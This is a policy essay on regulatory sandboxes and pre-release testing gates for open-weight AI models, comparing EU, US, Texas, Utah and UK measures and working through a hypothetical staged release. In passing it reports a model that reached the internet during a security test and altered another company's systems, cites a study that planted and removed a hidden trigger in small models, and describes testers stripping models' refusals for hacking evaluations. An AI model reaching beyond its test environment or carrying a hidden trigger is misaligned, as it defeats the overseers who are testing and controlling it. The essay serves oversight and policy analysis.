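The recommendation is not binding, so it exempts nobody from any rules. Governments that follow it will still need power under their own law to grant exemptions, and they cannot use it to set aside the AI Act, which binds them. *National Regulatory Sandboxes* (Divissenko, 2026) argues that the Commission's proposal for the recommendation, published in September, was more than administrative coordination. It describes the proposal as a quiet attempt to simplify regulation from the bottom up, with experience from national tests gradually reshaping the rules.

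That could matter for companies that want to use open models in fields such as transport or health, where national rules often stand in the way.

### The SANDBOX Act

Cruz's bill would go much further than the EU in relaxing rules, because it would suspend the rule itself instead of the penalty. A company would apply to OSTP, the White House science office, and identify the federal rule it wanted suspended. OSTP would pass the application to the agency responsible. If the agency did not answer in time, OSTP would assume it had no objection. If the agency refused, the company could appeal to OSTP's director, who could overrule it. A waiver would last two years, and the company could renew it for up to ten years in total. Congress has not enacted the bill.

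The bill covers only federal rules, so a waiver would leave state law in place, including the safety laws that some states have passed for the largest AI developers. Those state laws affect most publishers of weights more directly than anything a federal agency enforces. The bill would do little for publishers themselves, because there is no federal rule on releasing weights to waive.

Supporters would reply that sandboxes are meant to get AI into use, and that a developer benefits when its customers face fewer obstacles. That is a fair point for a company that sells services around its open models, but a weaker one for a university or volunteer project, which earns nothing when a bank adopts its work.

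The bill's default in favour of applicants could matter more in future if a federal agency adopted a release gate and the bill's waivers extended to it. A developer could then ask to skip the test, and if an agency with too few experts missed the deadline, the waiver would be approved without anyone having examined the model. Ordinarily, approval by silence exposes people to a product for a while, and the agency can correct its mistake by refusing to renew the waiver. That would not undo the release of an open model, because its weights cannot be recalled. Nabil's objection that OSTP lacks the expertise of the agencies it could overrule is strongest in this case.

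### Texas and Utah

Texas's Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, which took effect on 1 January 2026, created a sandbox run by the state's Department of Information Resources. A participant can test an AI system for up to 36 months, with extensions for good cause, without the licence or registration the activity would normally require. During that time, the state's attorney general cannot prosecute the participant for breaking a rule the programme has waived. The participant must report every three months on how the system performs and mitigates risks.

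The Texas sandbox cannot waive the same Act's central prohibitions, which forbid people to develop or deploy AI with the intention of, for example, encouraging suicide or crime, or producing child sexual abuse material. These prohibitions are the part of the Act most likely to concern someone who publishes a model, because they apply to developers as well as users. The sandbox does offer relief from licensing rules, but a publisher does not need it. Keeping the prohibitions in force is reasonable, since nobody has a good reason to test a model designed to encourage suicide. And because the prohibitions depend on intention, a developer who releases a general model in good faith has little to fear from them.

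Utah's two-year agreements likewise suspend state rules about what people may do with AI. If Doctronic's prescription system had run on an open-weight model, its agreement would have helped Doctronic just as much but done nothing for the model's developer.

The Utah and Texas programmes each grant regulatory relief only within their own state. That is enough for a clinic in Salt Lake City or an insurer in Houston, but not for a developer whose model can be downloaded anywhere.

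### Government access before release

The American measure that applies closest to a model's release offers developers no regulatory relief. An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would give the US government access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The order states that it does not create a licensing requirement.

Oversight has been less voluntary in practice. That month the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July, and OpenAI at first limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions*, an article that Lawfare published in October, described the result as effectively a licensing system.

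Because these models were hosted, the government could order Anthropic to withdraw them and then allow them back about three weeks later. If Anthropic had published the weights, that order would have come too late, and the government could have acted only in the 30 days before release. That is little time for testers to repeat what OpenAI did with gpt-oss, though it is more than any of the sandboxes provides.

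In November The Information reported that Trump administration officials would not disclose details of their AI testing framework (*Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*). Outsiders cannot tell what the government tests for, how it treats open-weight models, or what happens to a model that does badly. A developer planning an open release would want to know all of this in advance. Sandboxes are better in one respect, because a firm and the regulator agree on a written plan before the firm starts.

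### Britain's proposed AI Growth Lab

In October 2025 the UK government proposed an AI Growth Lab, which would let firms test AI products under supervision while the government temporarily relaxed or suspended particular regulations. Unlike the FCA's sandbox, it would operate across the economy, in areas such as health care, professional services, transport and manufacturing. The government asked for evidence until early January 2026, including on whether it or individual regulators should run the Lab.

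That choice affects how much relief the Lab could give. Most regulators, like the FCA, can waive only their own rules, but a central Lab with power to suspend legislation could remove obstacles that none of them can. Nabil's objection to OSTP would then apply to the Lab too.

As proposed, the Lab had nothing to offer developers who publish model weights. The regulations the government considered relaxing apply to people who use AI in regulated work. No British law requires a developer to get permission before uploading a model, so the Lab would have no such requirement to lift. A British developer who wants an outside assessment of its model before release would do better to approach the UK AI Security Institute, which already tests open models for dangerous abilities.

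### Relief for use, none for release

| Measure | Status in December 2026 | What it eases | What it covers | What a publisher of weights gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU national sandboxes | Due by 2 August 2027 | Fines under the AI Act, and under other laws whose regulators take part | AI systems before they reach the market | Advice on its own products, or a place as another firm's partner |
| EU-level sandbox | Optional, no date | The same | Mainly systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model | Advice on its own products from the office that supervises models |
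| EU open-source exemptions | In force | Documentation duties | Models below the systemic-risk level, and some systems | Permanent relief, with no test |
| Council recommendation | Agreed on 4 December 2026, not binding | Nothing directly | Sandboxes in all fields | Nothing directly |
| SANDBOX Act | Not enacted | Federal rules, for up to ten years | AI products and services | Nothing under present federal rules |
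| Texas | In force | State licensing and other rules, normally for up to 36 months | AI systems | Little, since the central prohibitions stay |
| Utah | In force | State rules, for up to two years | Pilots of AI products | Nothing directly |
| US order of June 2026 | In force, details undisclosed | Nothing | The most advanced models before release | Possible government testing |
| UK AI Growth Lab | Proposed in October 2025 | Selected regulations | AI products in regulated sectors | Nothing as proposed |

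Almost all the relief in the table concerns deployment, meaning the use of a model to serve customers or patients. Legislators built these programmes around the rules that firms complained about, and few of those rules restrict publishing a model.

Today's sandboxes can hardly serve as a loophole for publishing open models, because publishers have little regulation to escape.

A regulator who supervises only deployment sees an open model after its release, which nobody can reverse. The weights inside a triage tool may have been public for a year by the time the tool enters a national sandbox. If the test uncovers a dangerous ability, the authority can keep the tool off the market and warn the AI Office, but anyone who wants that ability can still use the downloaded weights.

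Developers above the EU's systemic-risk threshold have the most need of supervised testing before release. They have a legal duty to test their models, a regulator with the power to examine them, and a product they cannot take back once it is public. Article 57 gives them a place to test a chatbot, but they would need a separate arrangement with the AI Office to have the model itself examined before they upload it.

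## Can a national sandbox bind when similar models are published abroad?

A government could require developers to test a model under supervision before publishing its weights. The rule would bind developers in that country, but people there could still download a similar model published abroad. Financial firms gained little by moving to Arizona's sandbox because its relief stopped at the state border, whereas published weights cross borders immediately. A testing rule in one country might therefore change where a dangerous model comes from without changing who can get it. How much this matters depends on how good the foreign models are and whether their own governments would ever block their release.

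### How far open models trail

Chinese companies publish the strongest open models. In July 2026, the leaders were Z.AI's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. Z.AI has since published GLM-5.3, and Moonshot has published Kimi K3.1 Pro.

The UK AI Security Institute measures how far open models lag behind closed ones by finding the closed model that an open one matches and counting the months between their releases. For its July estimate, it gave each model five attempts at 70 short hacking tasks, the hardest of which would normally need a specialist with ten years' experience. The open model GLM-5.2 did about as well as two closed models that were four months older. In a simulated attack on a company network, which the institute thinks would take an expert 20 hours, GLM-5.2 matched a model almost seven months older. Through most of 2025 the lag had been six to ten months.

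The institute treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has few such networks and because a model may stall from poor long-range planning rather than a lack of hacking skill. It also made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open models, so the true lag may be slightly shorter.

In December the institute repeated the exercise on three new networks with stronger defences. Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, according to *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), and the institute concluded that the gap had broadly held. The research group Epoch AI instead merges many benchmarks into one scale. Barry ranks GLM-5.3 as the best open model on its cyber scale in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. For general ability, Epoch AI put the average lag in early 2026 at four months.

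| Test | Open model | Closed model or level it matched | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| 70 short hacking tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| Simulated network attack | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| Three harder networks | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Mythos 5 | About 5 months, counting from the release of the weights |
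| Epoch's cyber scale | GLM-5.3 | The best closed models of the time | 6–7 months |
| Epoch's general scale | Average of the leading open models | The best closed models of the time | 4 months |

A short lag can still mean a large difference in ability. In July the UK institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Moonshot's earlier Kimi K3 and found it significantly weaker at hacking than the newest closed models (*Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). CAISI had found much the same of GLM-5.2. That April, two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had made some of the largest jumps the British testers had ever seen, so models a few months behind missed large gains.

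### What Beijing has signalled

Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July that countries should encourage open source and openness. The phrase about openness goes back to a 2017 plan, written before modern language models existed. Xi's next point was about keeping AI secure and controllable, and he ended the speech with a call for better measures against loss of control. In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) concludes that the Chinese government wants both openness and control and has not decided how to balance them. Webster thinks some observers misread the speech as a decision to keep releasing weights whatever the risk.

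The Chinese government could stop Chinese companies from publishing weights, by law or by other means. Webster infers that officials did not consider DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 an unacceptable risk and had reasons to like the releases. Open models put Chinese technology into workflows around the world, may bring customers to Chinese cloud companies, and undercut expensive American services.

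Webster doubts that Beijing will crack down on open models for helping dissidents organise, though many people expect it to, because Chinese platforms check users' identities and monitor posts, so anyone trying to reach a large audience would be easy to trace. Webster thinks Beijing is more likely to act when open models make cyberattacks on China easier, and pointed out in August that the best Chinese models were still well behind at hacking.

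That reassurance weakened in November, when Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro and Beijing did not stop it, although the model could match one of the most advanced American systems of June. Moonshot had tried to make the model less dangerous by cutting hacking data before the release, according to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, calls the company's account of how it measured and reduced the model's ability to write working attacks unusually frank for a launch announcement. The British result shows that the model kept plenty of that ability, but measuring the effect of the cut would require testing a version without the cut.

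### What a government can still reach

A government has the most power over developers in its own country, because it can inspect their models before release and punish companies that ignore the rules. It can also regulate some foreign developers. For example, the EU's AI Act applies to any developer that puts a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever it is based, though fines are hard to collect from companies with no business in Europe.

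The United States reviews less than it could. The White House's voluntary framework examines certain closed models for cyber risk but reportedly does not cover open ones so far, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. This is close to a loophole, because a developer can avoid the review by releasing the model openly. A contributor to Tech Policy Press argues that banning open models would be a terrible idea but that this doesn't justify exempting them from requirements to reduce risk. *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) proposes the same mandatory safety tests for Chinese models as for any others.

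Hosting platforms are another point of control. Hugging Face is an American company, so the US government could order it to remove a model file. Lawfare reported in September that one proposal in this year's dispute was to make companies liable for hosting Chinese models. Chinese sites such as Alibaba's ModelScope would still carry them. Removal would deter casual users and hinder researchers, but a determined attacker would download the model elsewhere.

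Cloud providers matter more for the largest models. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, which fill 1.4 terabytes even when compressed to half a byte each. That is more than the memory of 40 high-end gaming graphics cards, so most people who want to run such a model at full speed will rent it from a cloud provider. The International Center for Law & Economics, a think tank sceptical of regulation, therefore recommends paying attention to cloud services, identity systems and monitoring tools instead of relying on chip controls. *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026), published on the center's blog Truth on the Market, similarly argues that the companies that provide access to a model are best placed to stop abuse.

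The weakness of this approach is that some providers will not check their customers, and renting is cheap. A long run of the simulated network attack cost the British testers about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, at the developers' advertised prices. Smaller models can run without a cloud provider, so customer checks would not cover them.

A government can also tell banks, hospitals and its own departments which models they may use. This protects their customers and data but does little to stop attackers, who, as Amodei observed, are unlikely to be legitimate businesses.

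### Export controls before and after publication

An export control requires a company to get a government licence before it sends something abroad or gives a foreign person access to it. Khawam opens his account of export controls with the order that made Anthropic withdraw Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 on 12 June. The order covered any foreign person, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic could not check each user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for all customers worldwide.

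The control was very blunt, and it worked only because Anthropic hosted the models. For published weights, Khawam thinks export controls can work only at the right chokepoints, meaning places that the activity has to pass through and that a government can reach. By that standard, controls on the weights file can work only until the developer uploads it. Governments can still control the advanced chips needed to train the next model and the computing power needed to run the largest existing ones, because these are scarce, physical and come from few suppliers.

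A contributor to Just Security explains that restricting an open model itself would force developers to check the identity of everyone who downloads it, which would end open access. Domestic innovation would suffer, and people at home could still misuse the model. American officials have generally avoided such restrictions. A rule that the Biden administration issued in January 2025, and that its successor dropped, controlled exports of the most advanced closed weights but exempted published ones. Developers could therefore avoid that rule by publishing their weights, as they can with the present voluntary review.

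The June directive also provides the best-known evidence that foreign developers keep publishing models while the United States restricts its own. Z.AI released GLM-5.2 under a permissive licence the next day, according to a Lawfare article which argues that denying technology to rivals does not keep the United States ahead. Z.AI must have been preparing the release already, so the directive did not cause it, and GLM-5.2 was weaker than the models Anthropic had withdrawn. The November release is stronger evidence because it let anybody download a model that performed as well as Mythos 5 on the British institute's new networks, about five months after the Commerce Department restricted Mythos 5.

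### Would an American gate survive in court?

The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects free speech, and American courts are especially hostile to prior restraints, which require people to get official permission before they publish. If model weights are speech, requiring a licence to publish them is a prior restraint.

The closest earlier case also involved export controls. In the 1990s the mathematician Daniel Bernstein wanted to publish the source code of an encryption program, and the government required an export licence. A federal appeals court ruled for Bernstein in 1999, reasoning that programmers use source code to express ideas to one another. The court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the government then loosened its rules, so the ruling never became binding precedent.

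Rozenshtein (2024) argues in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* that weights mainly instruct a machine and that people do not use them to exchange ideas. An opposing essay in Lawfare describes language models as models of expressive activity and therefore "pure speech". On that view a court would apply strict scrutiny, which requires the government to have a compelling reason for a law and to restrict no more speech than necessary. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* takes a middle position. It argues that a chatbot naming its favourite Beatle is not passing on the opinion of anyone at the company, so its output is hard to see as one person speaking to another. But it does not claim that every law on weights would be constitutional.

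Courts have not settled whether model weights are speech, so Vagle's advice to build free-speech protections into any licensing scheme is sensible. The protections would give the scheme a chance of surviving if a court decides that weights are speech, and the government would lose little by including them if it decides otherwise.

Mark and Scher (2025), in *Constitutional Law and AI Governance*, think the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. They also say a licensing scheme would need clear standards, prompt decisions, review by a judge, and the burden of proof on the government. These requirements resemble those the Supreme Court set for film censors in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965).

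A copy of the FCA's sandbox would do badly on these criteria. The FCA weighs matters of judgement such as novelty and benefit to consumers, and rejected applicants cannot appeal. The biggest problem is the burden of proof. Özcan and colleagues want developers to demonstrate safety before they publish, whereas Mark and Scher's list would require officials to demonstrate danger, and quickly. If the government's testers ran out of time, or could not tell whether a model was dangerous, the developer could publish it. An American gate that follows the list will therefore tend to allow release when there is little evidence, which is when waiting is most valuable.

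A sandbox that developers join voluntarily raises much less of a constitutional problem, and other countries have their own rules on speech.

### Futile, or worth a few months?

Schiffer argued in Just Security in August that restrictions at home would be futile or worse. Most governments, universities and start-ups will never train a frontier model and will build on open ones. If the United States shut down its own open-weight development, it probably could not slow China, and the rest of the world would build on Chinese models. This argument against ending open development applies less strongly to a gate that most models would pass. The Lawfare writers who consider denial a failure also reject the argument that domestic rules would simply hand the lead to an unregulated China.

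The case for a gate is that it delays the open release of a capability. The delay is the shorter of two periods: the time the gate holds back the domestic model, and the time by which a foreign open equivalent would trail that model. Suppose an American company wants to publish a model as good as the best closed ones, and a Chinese equivalent would follow five months later. A three-month test would delay the capability's open release by three months, and a permanent refusal would delay it by only five. If an equivalent is already public, even a permanent refusal gains no time, which is the marginal-risk argument again.

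A national gate is therefore useful only for the few releases that would advance the open frontier. American companies are not currently making those releases. They publish models such as gpt-oss and Inkling but keep their best ones on their own servers, so an American gate would mainly guard against one of them changing that policy. Moonshot, Z.AI and DeepSeek now set the open frontier, and only Beijing could impose a gate on their releases.

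A few months help more against some dangers than others. The UK institute describes the lag in hacking ability as time for defenders to prepare, by using the best closed models to find and repair weaknesses before attackers have similar tools without safeguards. Five months is enough to fix a lot of software, but it would achieve much less against a biological weapon, which Amodei expects would take years to defend against.

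Open models also help defenders. The Next Web reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help protect itself during a security breach. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says that a system that stops one attack can then stop millions. Papadatos, of the safety group SaferAI, calls this overstated because hospitals can't change their methods in a week, as a ransomware gang can. Papadatos is more persuasive about hospitals, but Delangue is more persuasive about companies with their own security engineers.

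Supporters of a gate also hope that foreign developers would come to follow its terms. Two Chinese developers already stage their releases. Z.AI let security partners test GLM-5.3 before publishing it. Moonshot opened hosted access to Kimi K3.1 Pro in late October and promised the weights by 4 November, which left outsiders less than two weeks to find problems. Neither case shows that foreign rules influenced the company, and hosting a model first also lets a developer earn money from it before competitors can run it.

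The futility argument is right about the typical open release and too sweeping about the exceptional one. Four kinds of evidence would show how often the exception matters:

- **Release dates.** If, now that the European Commission can enforce the AI Act, developers above the systemic-risk threshold keep publishing on the same schedule but leave Europe out, or if equivalents of delayed models appear elsewhere just as soon, the gate is only moving publication around.
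- **The effect of secrecy on the lag.** If holding weights back kept rivals behind, the lag should be long and stable while American companies publish little. The British estimates fell from six to ten months to four to seven during such a period. This counts somewhat against the gate, although better Chinese training methods or distillation from hosted models could also explain it.
- **What defenders do with the time.** Researchers could count how many of the serious flaws that a closed model finds are still unrepaired when an open model of equal skill comes out. If most are, the delay has bought very little.
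- **Beijing's decisions.** One blocked or delayed Chinese release, or a Chinese test that developers must pass before publishing, would greatly strengthen the case for gates elsewhere, because the foreign equivalent would no longer arrive on its own schedule.

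## How a sandbox could be built around publication that cannot be undone

Even a gate that holds back only a few releases needs a procedure. No country yet runs a sandbox for publishing model weights, but policy researchers have proposed parts of one. The World Health Organization (WHO) has also advised governments on testing genetically modified mosquitoes, some of which nobody could recapture after release.

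### Opening a model in steps

Özcan and colleagues propose a tiered release in which developers would publish most models as they do now but keep a staged release plan ready for the few that exceed a safety threshold. If such a model were useful to science, the developer would offer downloads only to researchers whose credentials it had checked, much as UK Biobank shares health data with approved scientists who meet its security standards. Other people could use the model in a closed computing environment without receiving the weights. Under the proposal, AI safety institutes would set the thresholds, developers would build and pay for the access systems, and governments would prepare for the misuse that these controls fail to prevent.

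Checked downloads are the weak point because every approved researcher would hold a complete copy, and a single leak would have the same effect as publication. The closed environment avoids this, but somebody has to run it for years. Özcan and colleagues accept that burden. They also accept that some future models may be too dangerous for any tier, which would leave most of the world without access to those models. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, a shorter version of the argument, warns that restricted access to weights would need careful new design.

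Thinking Machines comes closest to doing this in practice. Its plan starts with a limited group of hosted users and widens to monitored public access. Along the way, vetted defenders can fine-tune the model on the company's servers, and vetted safety researchers can examine its internals. At each stage, the company intends to choose "the most open option the evidence supports". Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reports that the company previewed a smaller model, Inkling-Small, in July 2026 and held back the weights until it had finished testing.

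Thinking Machines runs the whole process itself. It chose the four outside testers and judged their results, and it acknowledges that it has not yet settled what evidence should justify each move or what should halt one. Outsiders would find it hard to fill the gap because, as Willison (2026) observed in *Inkling*, the document describing Inkling was much shorter than those American laboratories usually publish. A sandbox would add written stopping rules and somebody other than the developer to apply them.

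### An antitrust safe harbour in return for open releases

American AI companies have asked Congress for a safe harbour from antitrust law so that they can cooperate against threats such as the theft and distillation of their models. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, published in October 2026, proposes that any laboratory claiming the safe harbour should have to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once each has passed an independent risk evaluation. The think tank argues that developers build on Chinese models partly because American open releases are one-offs that nobody can plan around.

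The laboratories would lose sales, because any company with servers can host a published model, and competition among hosts pushes the price towards the cost of computing. Congress would have to pass the law, and an independent party would have to test every scheduled release.

Whether the companies would accept depends on how much they need the protection. According to Lawfare, courts condemn price-fixing outright but weigh the benefits and harms of most other agreements between competitors, so joint safety work on unreleased models is legally uncertain but not clearly forbidden. In *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, Schnabel and Crane (2026) think the uncertainty deters useful work and support a bill to remove it. The lawyer Evan Miller disagrees, writing in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies already have several legal routes to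 cooperation. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) put the same disagreement to a panel of contributors in November. If Miller is right, the companies would be giving away models in return for protection they mostly have already.

A broader antitrust exemption would be worth more to them, but it has powerful opponents. AI companies have also asked for permission to slow development together, and the Trump administration dismissed the request as an attempt to keep competitors out, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. Senators had still tried to add an AI antitrust exemption to the defence bill, Gold (2026) reported in September in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*.

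The bargain also creates awkward incentives around the risk evaluation. If a laboratory kept its antitrust safe harbour after a model failed, a company that disliked giving models away would have a reason to want its models to fail. If the laboratory lost the safe harbour, it would press the evaluator to pass the model. One answer would be to require a substitute, such as an older or weaker model, whenever the scheduled one failed. The bargain does have an advantage over an ordinary sandbox, because the government could withdraw the safe harbour if the releases stopped.

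### Publishing a small relative of the model

Four researchers at the AI company Martian propose letting developers keep large models closed but requiring them to publish a small analogue of each one (Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues, 2025, *Require Frontier AI Labs To Release Small "Analog" Models*). The analogue would have 0.5% to 5% as many weights as its parent. The developer would train it on the parent's training data and outputs, and release it one to three months after the parent.

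An analogue with eight billion weights would cost an estimated $92,759 to make and host, about 0.1% of the cost of training a frontier model. Regulators would enforce the rule through existing laws, such as American export controls and the EU's AI Act, and could fine a company or suspend its future releases. Safety institutes would audit compliance. The scheme would be voluntary in its first year.

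The proposal depends on whether safety findings from a small model also hold in a large one. In one experiment that Upadhyay and colleagues cite, researchers planted a hidden trigger in a model with half a billion weights and found an adjustment to its internal signals that stopped the trigger from working. They carried the adjustment over to models with 1.5 billion and three billion weights, where it cut the trigger's success rate from nearly 100% to below 5%. A second team carried adjustments from models with one or three billion weights to one with eight billion. These results are encouraging, but the larger models were at most eight times the size of the smaller ones, while a frontier model could be 200 times the size of its analogue.

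The small model might also be more dangerous than its name suggests. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, so its analogue would have between 14 and 140 billion, well above the size for which Upadhyay and colleagues estimated the cost. They argue that an analogue would lack its parent's full abilities, yet they also cite evidence that such compression loses less than 2% of capability. Both claims can be true only if the loss is much larger at these sizes or falls mainly on the dangerous skills. An analogue would therefore need testing before release like any other model, and Upadhyay and colleagues do require a security evaluation. An analogue would serve AI safety researchers much better than a hospital that wants to run the best available model on its own machines.

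### Testing mosquitoes that nobody can recapture

Scientists can modify the mosquitoes that spread malaria and dengue so that they breed less or carry disease less well. The WHO's *Guidance framework for testing genetically modified mosquitoes* (2021) divides testing into four phases. Scientists start in laboratories and indoor cages, then move to large outdoor cages or small releases at isolated sites. Next, they make larger open releases and eventually measure whether fewer people fall ill. The last phase is routine use with continued monitoring. Researchers set criteria for continuing or stopping, the national authority approves each move, and an independent board monitors the trials that measure disease.

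This sequence works for insects whose modification dies out. It does not work for some gene drives, which pass a change to more offspring than normal inheritance would, so that a few released mosquitoes could spread it through a wild population. For these, the WHO advises a strict decision before any insect leaves the indoor laboratory. Where the target species lives nearby, it treats even an outdoor cage as the first stage of release, because a few escaped insects could spread the change.

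A regulator of AI models could draw the line in the same place. Hosted tests can grow in stages because the developer can reverse each stage. Handing the weights to 50 approved companies would count as publication, even if the developer chose them carefully.

The WHO also suggests trying a self-limiting version first, to gain experience before testing one that spreads. For AI, that could mean publishing a weaker model and checking whether testers had predicted how people would use it. The WHO warns that ending a gene drive trial early may be a mistake, because the change could keep spreading after scientists stop looking. Likewise, a developer that leaves a sandbox should not be able to end monitoring of a model it has published.

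The safety benchmark for gene-drive mosquitoes resembles marginal risk, in that they should do no more harm to human health than wild mosquitoes and no more harm to the ecosystem than conventional mosquito control. But the best public AI model changes every few months, while wild mosquitoes stay roughly the same from year to year. People may also try to retrain an open model to make it more dangerous, a problem that mosquito trials don't face. A mosquito trial also has a location, so the WHO can ask scientists to seek the agreement of the people who live there and of neighbouring countries, but a model that anyone can download has no equivalent community to consult.

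Nobody had released a gene-drive mosquito in the field when the WHO published the guidance. It therefore shows how careful people planned for a release they could not reverse, but provides no evidence that the plan works.

### A worked example

Suppose a company called Alder, with 45 staff, has trained a language model with 400 billion weights and wants to publish it. Its country requires permission to publish models above a certain level of ability. Three bodies run the sandbox. An office advises Alder and supervises its hosted service, a public testing institute attacks the model, and a release panel decides whether Alder may publish. The panel has seven members, including specialists in biology and computer security and someone who builds on open models. None of them works for a developer or the advice office. All the numbers are invented.

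| Step | Question | Evidence required | What stops it | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed testing, 6 weeks | What could a skilled attacker turn the model into? | Results after testers remove its refusals and retrain it for hacking and biology, and do the same to the best public models | A plausible lead of more than 5 points over public models on any danger test, or real help to a novice making a weapon | The panel, on the institute's results |
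| Vetted researchers, 6 weeks | What did the testers miss? | Reports from 60 researchers who fine-tune and inspect the model on Alder's servers | An attack that breaks a limit from sealed testing, or any copy leaving the servers | The institute can suspend access at once; the panel reviews within five days |
| Wider hosted access, 10 weeks | What goes wrong in ordinary use? | Logs, complaints and follow-up surveys from up to 20,000 users | One death or serious injury probably linked to the model, or a fault that Alder cannot fix within a week | Alder must suspend within 24 hours; the office can order it to |
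| Publication decision, 2 weeks | Would publishing add an acceptable risk? | All earlier results and a new comparison with public models | A broken limit, or no decision | The panel, with an appeal to a court |
| Monitoring, 2 years | Were the predictions right? | Tests of altered copies, incident reports, and checks on hosting sites | Nothing can stop the copies; the panel can hold back Alder's next model | The institute reports; the panel acts |

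During sealed testing, the model runs on machines without an internet connection. Testers have to check for themselves that the machines are offline. Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 reached the internet during a security test because an outside vendor had set the test up wrongly, and the model altered another company's systems, according to Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open-Weight Models*.

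If the tests run on Alder's own machines, the weights are safer from theft, but Alder could tamper with the results. *The AI Assessment Sandbox Configurator* (Buscemi, Castignani and colleagues, 2026) describes software for EU sandboxes that addresses this problem. The software is meant to run entirely inside a company's systems, give each party access only to what it needs, and keep a log that would reveal later changes. A live sandbox project has used its reporting functions, and the results went into an official exit report. However, the pilot did not test running the software inside a company, and the log so far covers only two parts of the system.

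The institute spends the same effort retraining Alder's model and the best public one, then gives both the same 400 hacking tasks. Alder's model solves 184 tasks and the public one 176, a lead of two percentage points. The true lead could be larger than the measured one, so the panel applies its limit to the largest plausible lead. Both models solved 160 of the tasks, Alder's alone solved 24, and the public one alone solved 16. The standard error of the difference is √(24 + 16 − 8²/400) ÷ 400, or about 1.6 points. Adding 1.645 standard errors to the measured lead gives a largest plausible lead of 4.6 points, which is within the panel's limit, so Alder passes. If the two models had attempted different sets of tasks and got the same scores, the largest plausible lead would have been about 7.8 points and Alder would have failed.

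In the second step, one research team connects Alder's model to a free debugging program. Alder's model now solves 236 tasks, while the public model with the same program solves 200. The nine-point lead exceeds the limit. The panel blocks publication for now but lets the hosted service continue, because Alder can still screen requests and close accounts there.

The hosted service then grows to 20,000 users. None reports serious harm in ten weeks, which suggests a rate below about 1 in 6,700 if users report reliably. Alder finds that the model gives wrong doses for some children's medicines when people ask in Portuguese, and fixes this for all users the same day.

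In week 20, a foreign developer publishes a stronger model, which solves 232 tasks with the debugging program. Alder's lead falls to one point. If the two models' results again differ on 40 tasks, the largest plausible lead is 3.6 points, and the panel allows Alder to publish in week 24. Without the foreign release, the panel would have refused and reviewed the decision every three months.

The sandbox delayed free access to this hacking ability by 20 weeks, giving security teams time to repair their systems with the help of the hosted model. The delay also lost Alder its lead, since its model would have been the best available for download in week 1 but was one of several by week 24.

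The panel's second limit caps how much a model may help a novice make a weapon, regardless of what other developers have published. This keeps small increases in risk from adding up, but the panel may sometimes hold back a model even though an equivalent one is already public.

Before Alder publishes, the institute records its predictions, for example that no altered copy will lead the public models by more than five points within six months. The regulator would check these predictions to find out whether sealed tests work. If a prediction proves wrong, the institute can warn cloud companies and the owners of vulnerable systems, and the panel can demand tougher tests of the next applicant.

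### Five rules against loopholes

Alder might be protected from fines while it hosts the model, but this relief should expire automatically when the test ends. To avoid a repeat of Wealthsimple's renewals, the office should be able to extend relief only once, for a published reason. The regulator should also have a deadline for replacing individual relief with a general rule. These limits could still fail if officials granted new relief under their ordinary powers, as they did in Canada. A cap on total users would make that less likely, since a small service is easier to close.

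No relief should cover publication, because nobody can undo a release that skipped its tests, as Microsoft found with WizardLM 2. The panel could not waive the tests, and its missing a deadline would never count as permission. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) found both problems in a proposed American framework, in which the testing agency could not block a release and a developer could go ahead if the agency ran out of time. If the panel is late, Alder should be able to ask a court to order a decision, but should not be able to publish in the meantime. American courts might not accept a rule that makes the developer wait. A developer could also get round the rule by publishing through a foreign affiliate, or by protecting its servers so poorly that somebody else can take the model and publish it.

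The institute should publish its results. The EU's exit reports can stay confidential, and the American review is even more secretive. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) points out that outsiders do not know which models the review covers. The institute could release its methods, the scores, the public models used for comparison and the panel's reasons within 30 days, while withholding instructions that would help attackers. The rule could fail if officials used that exception to withhold anything embarrassing. Publication may also change nothing. CIPL's *Learning from Practice* (2025), a comparison of sandboxes by a data-policy think tank, warns that exit reports have little value unless regulators add the lessons to their guidance.

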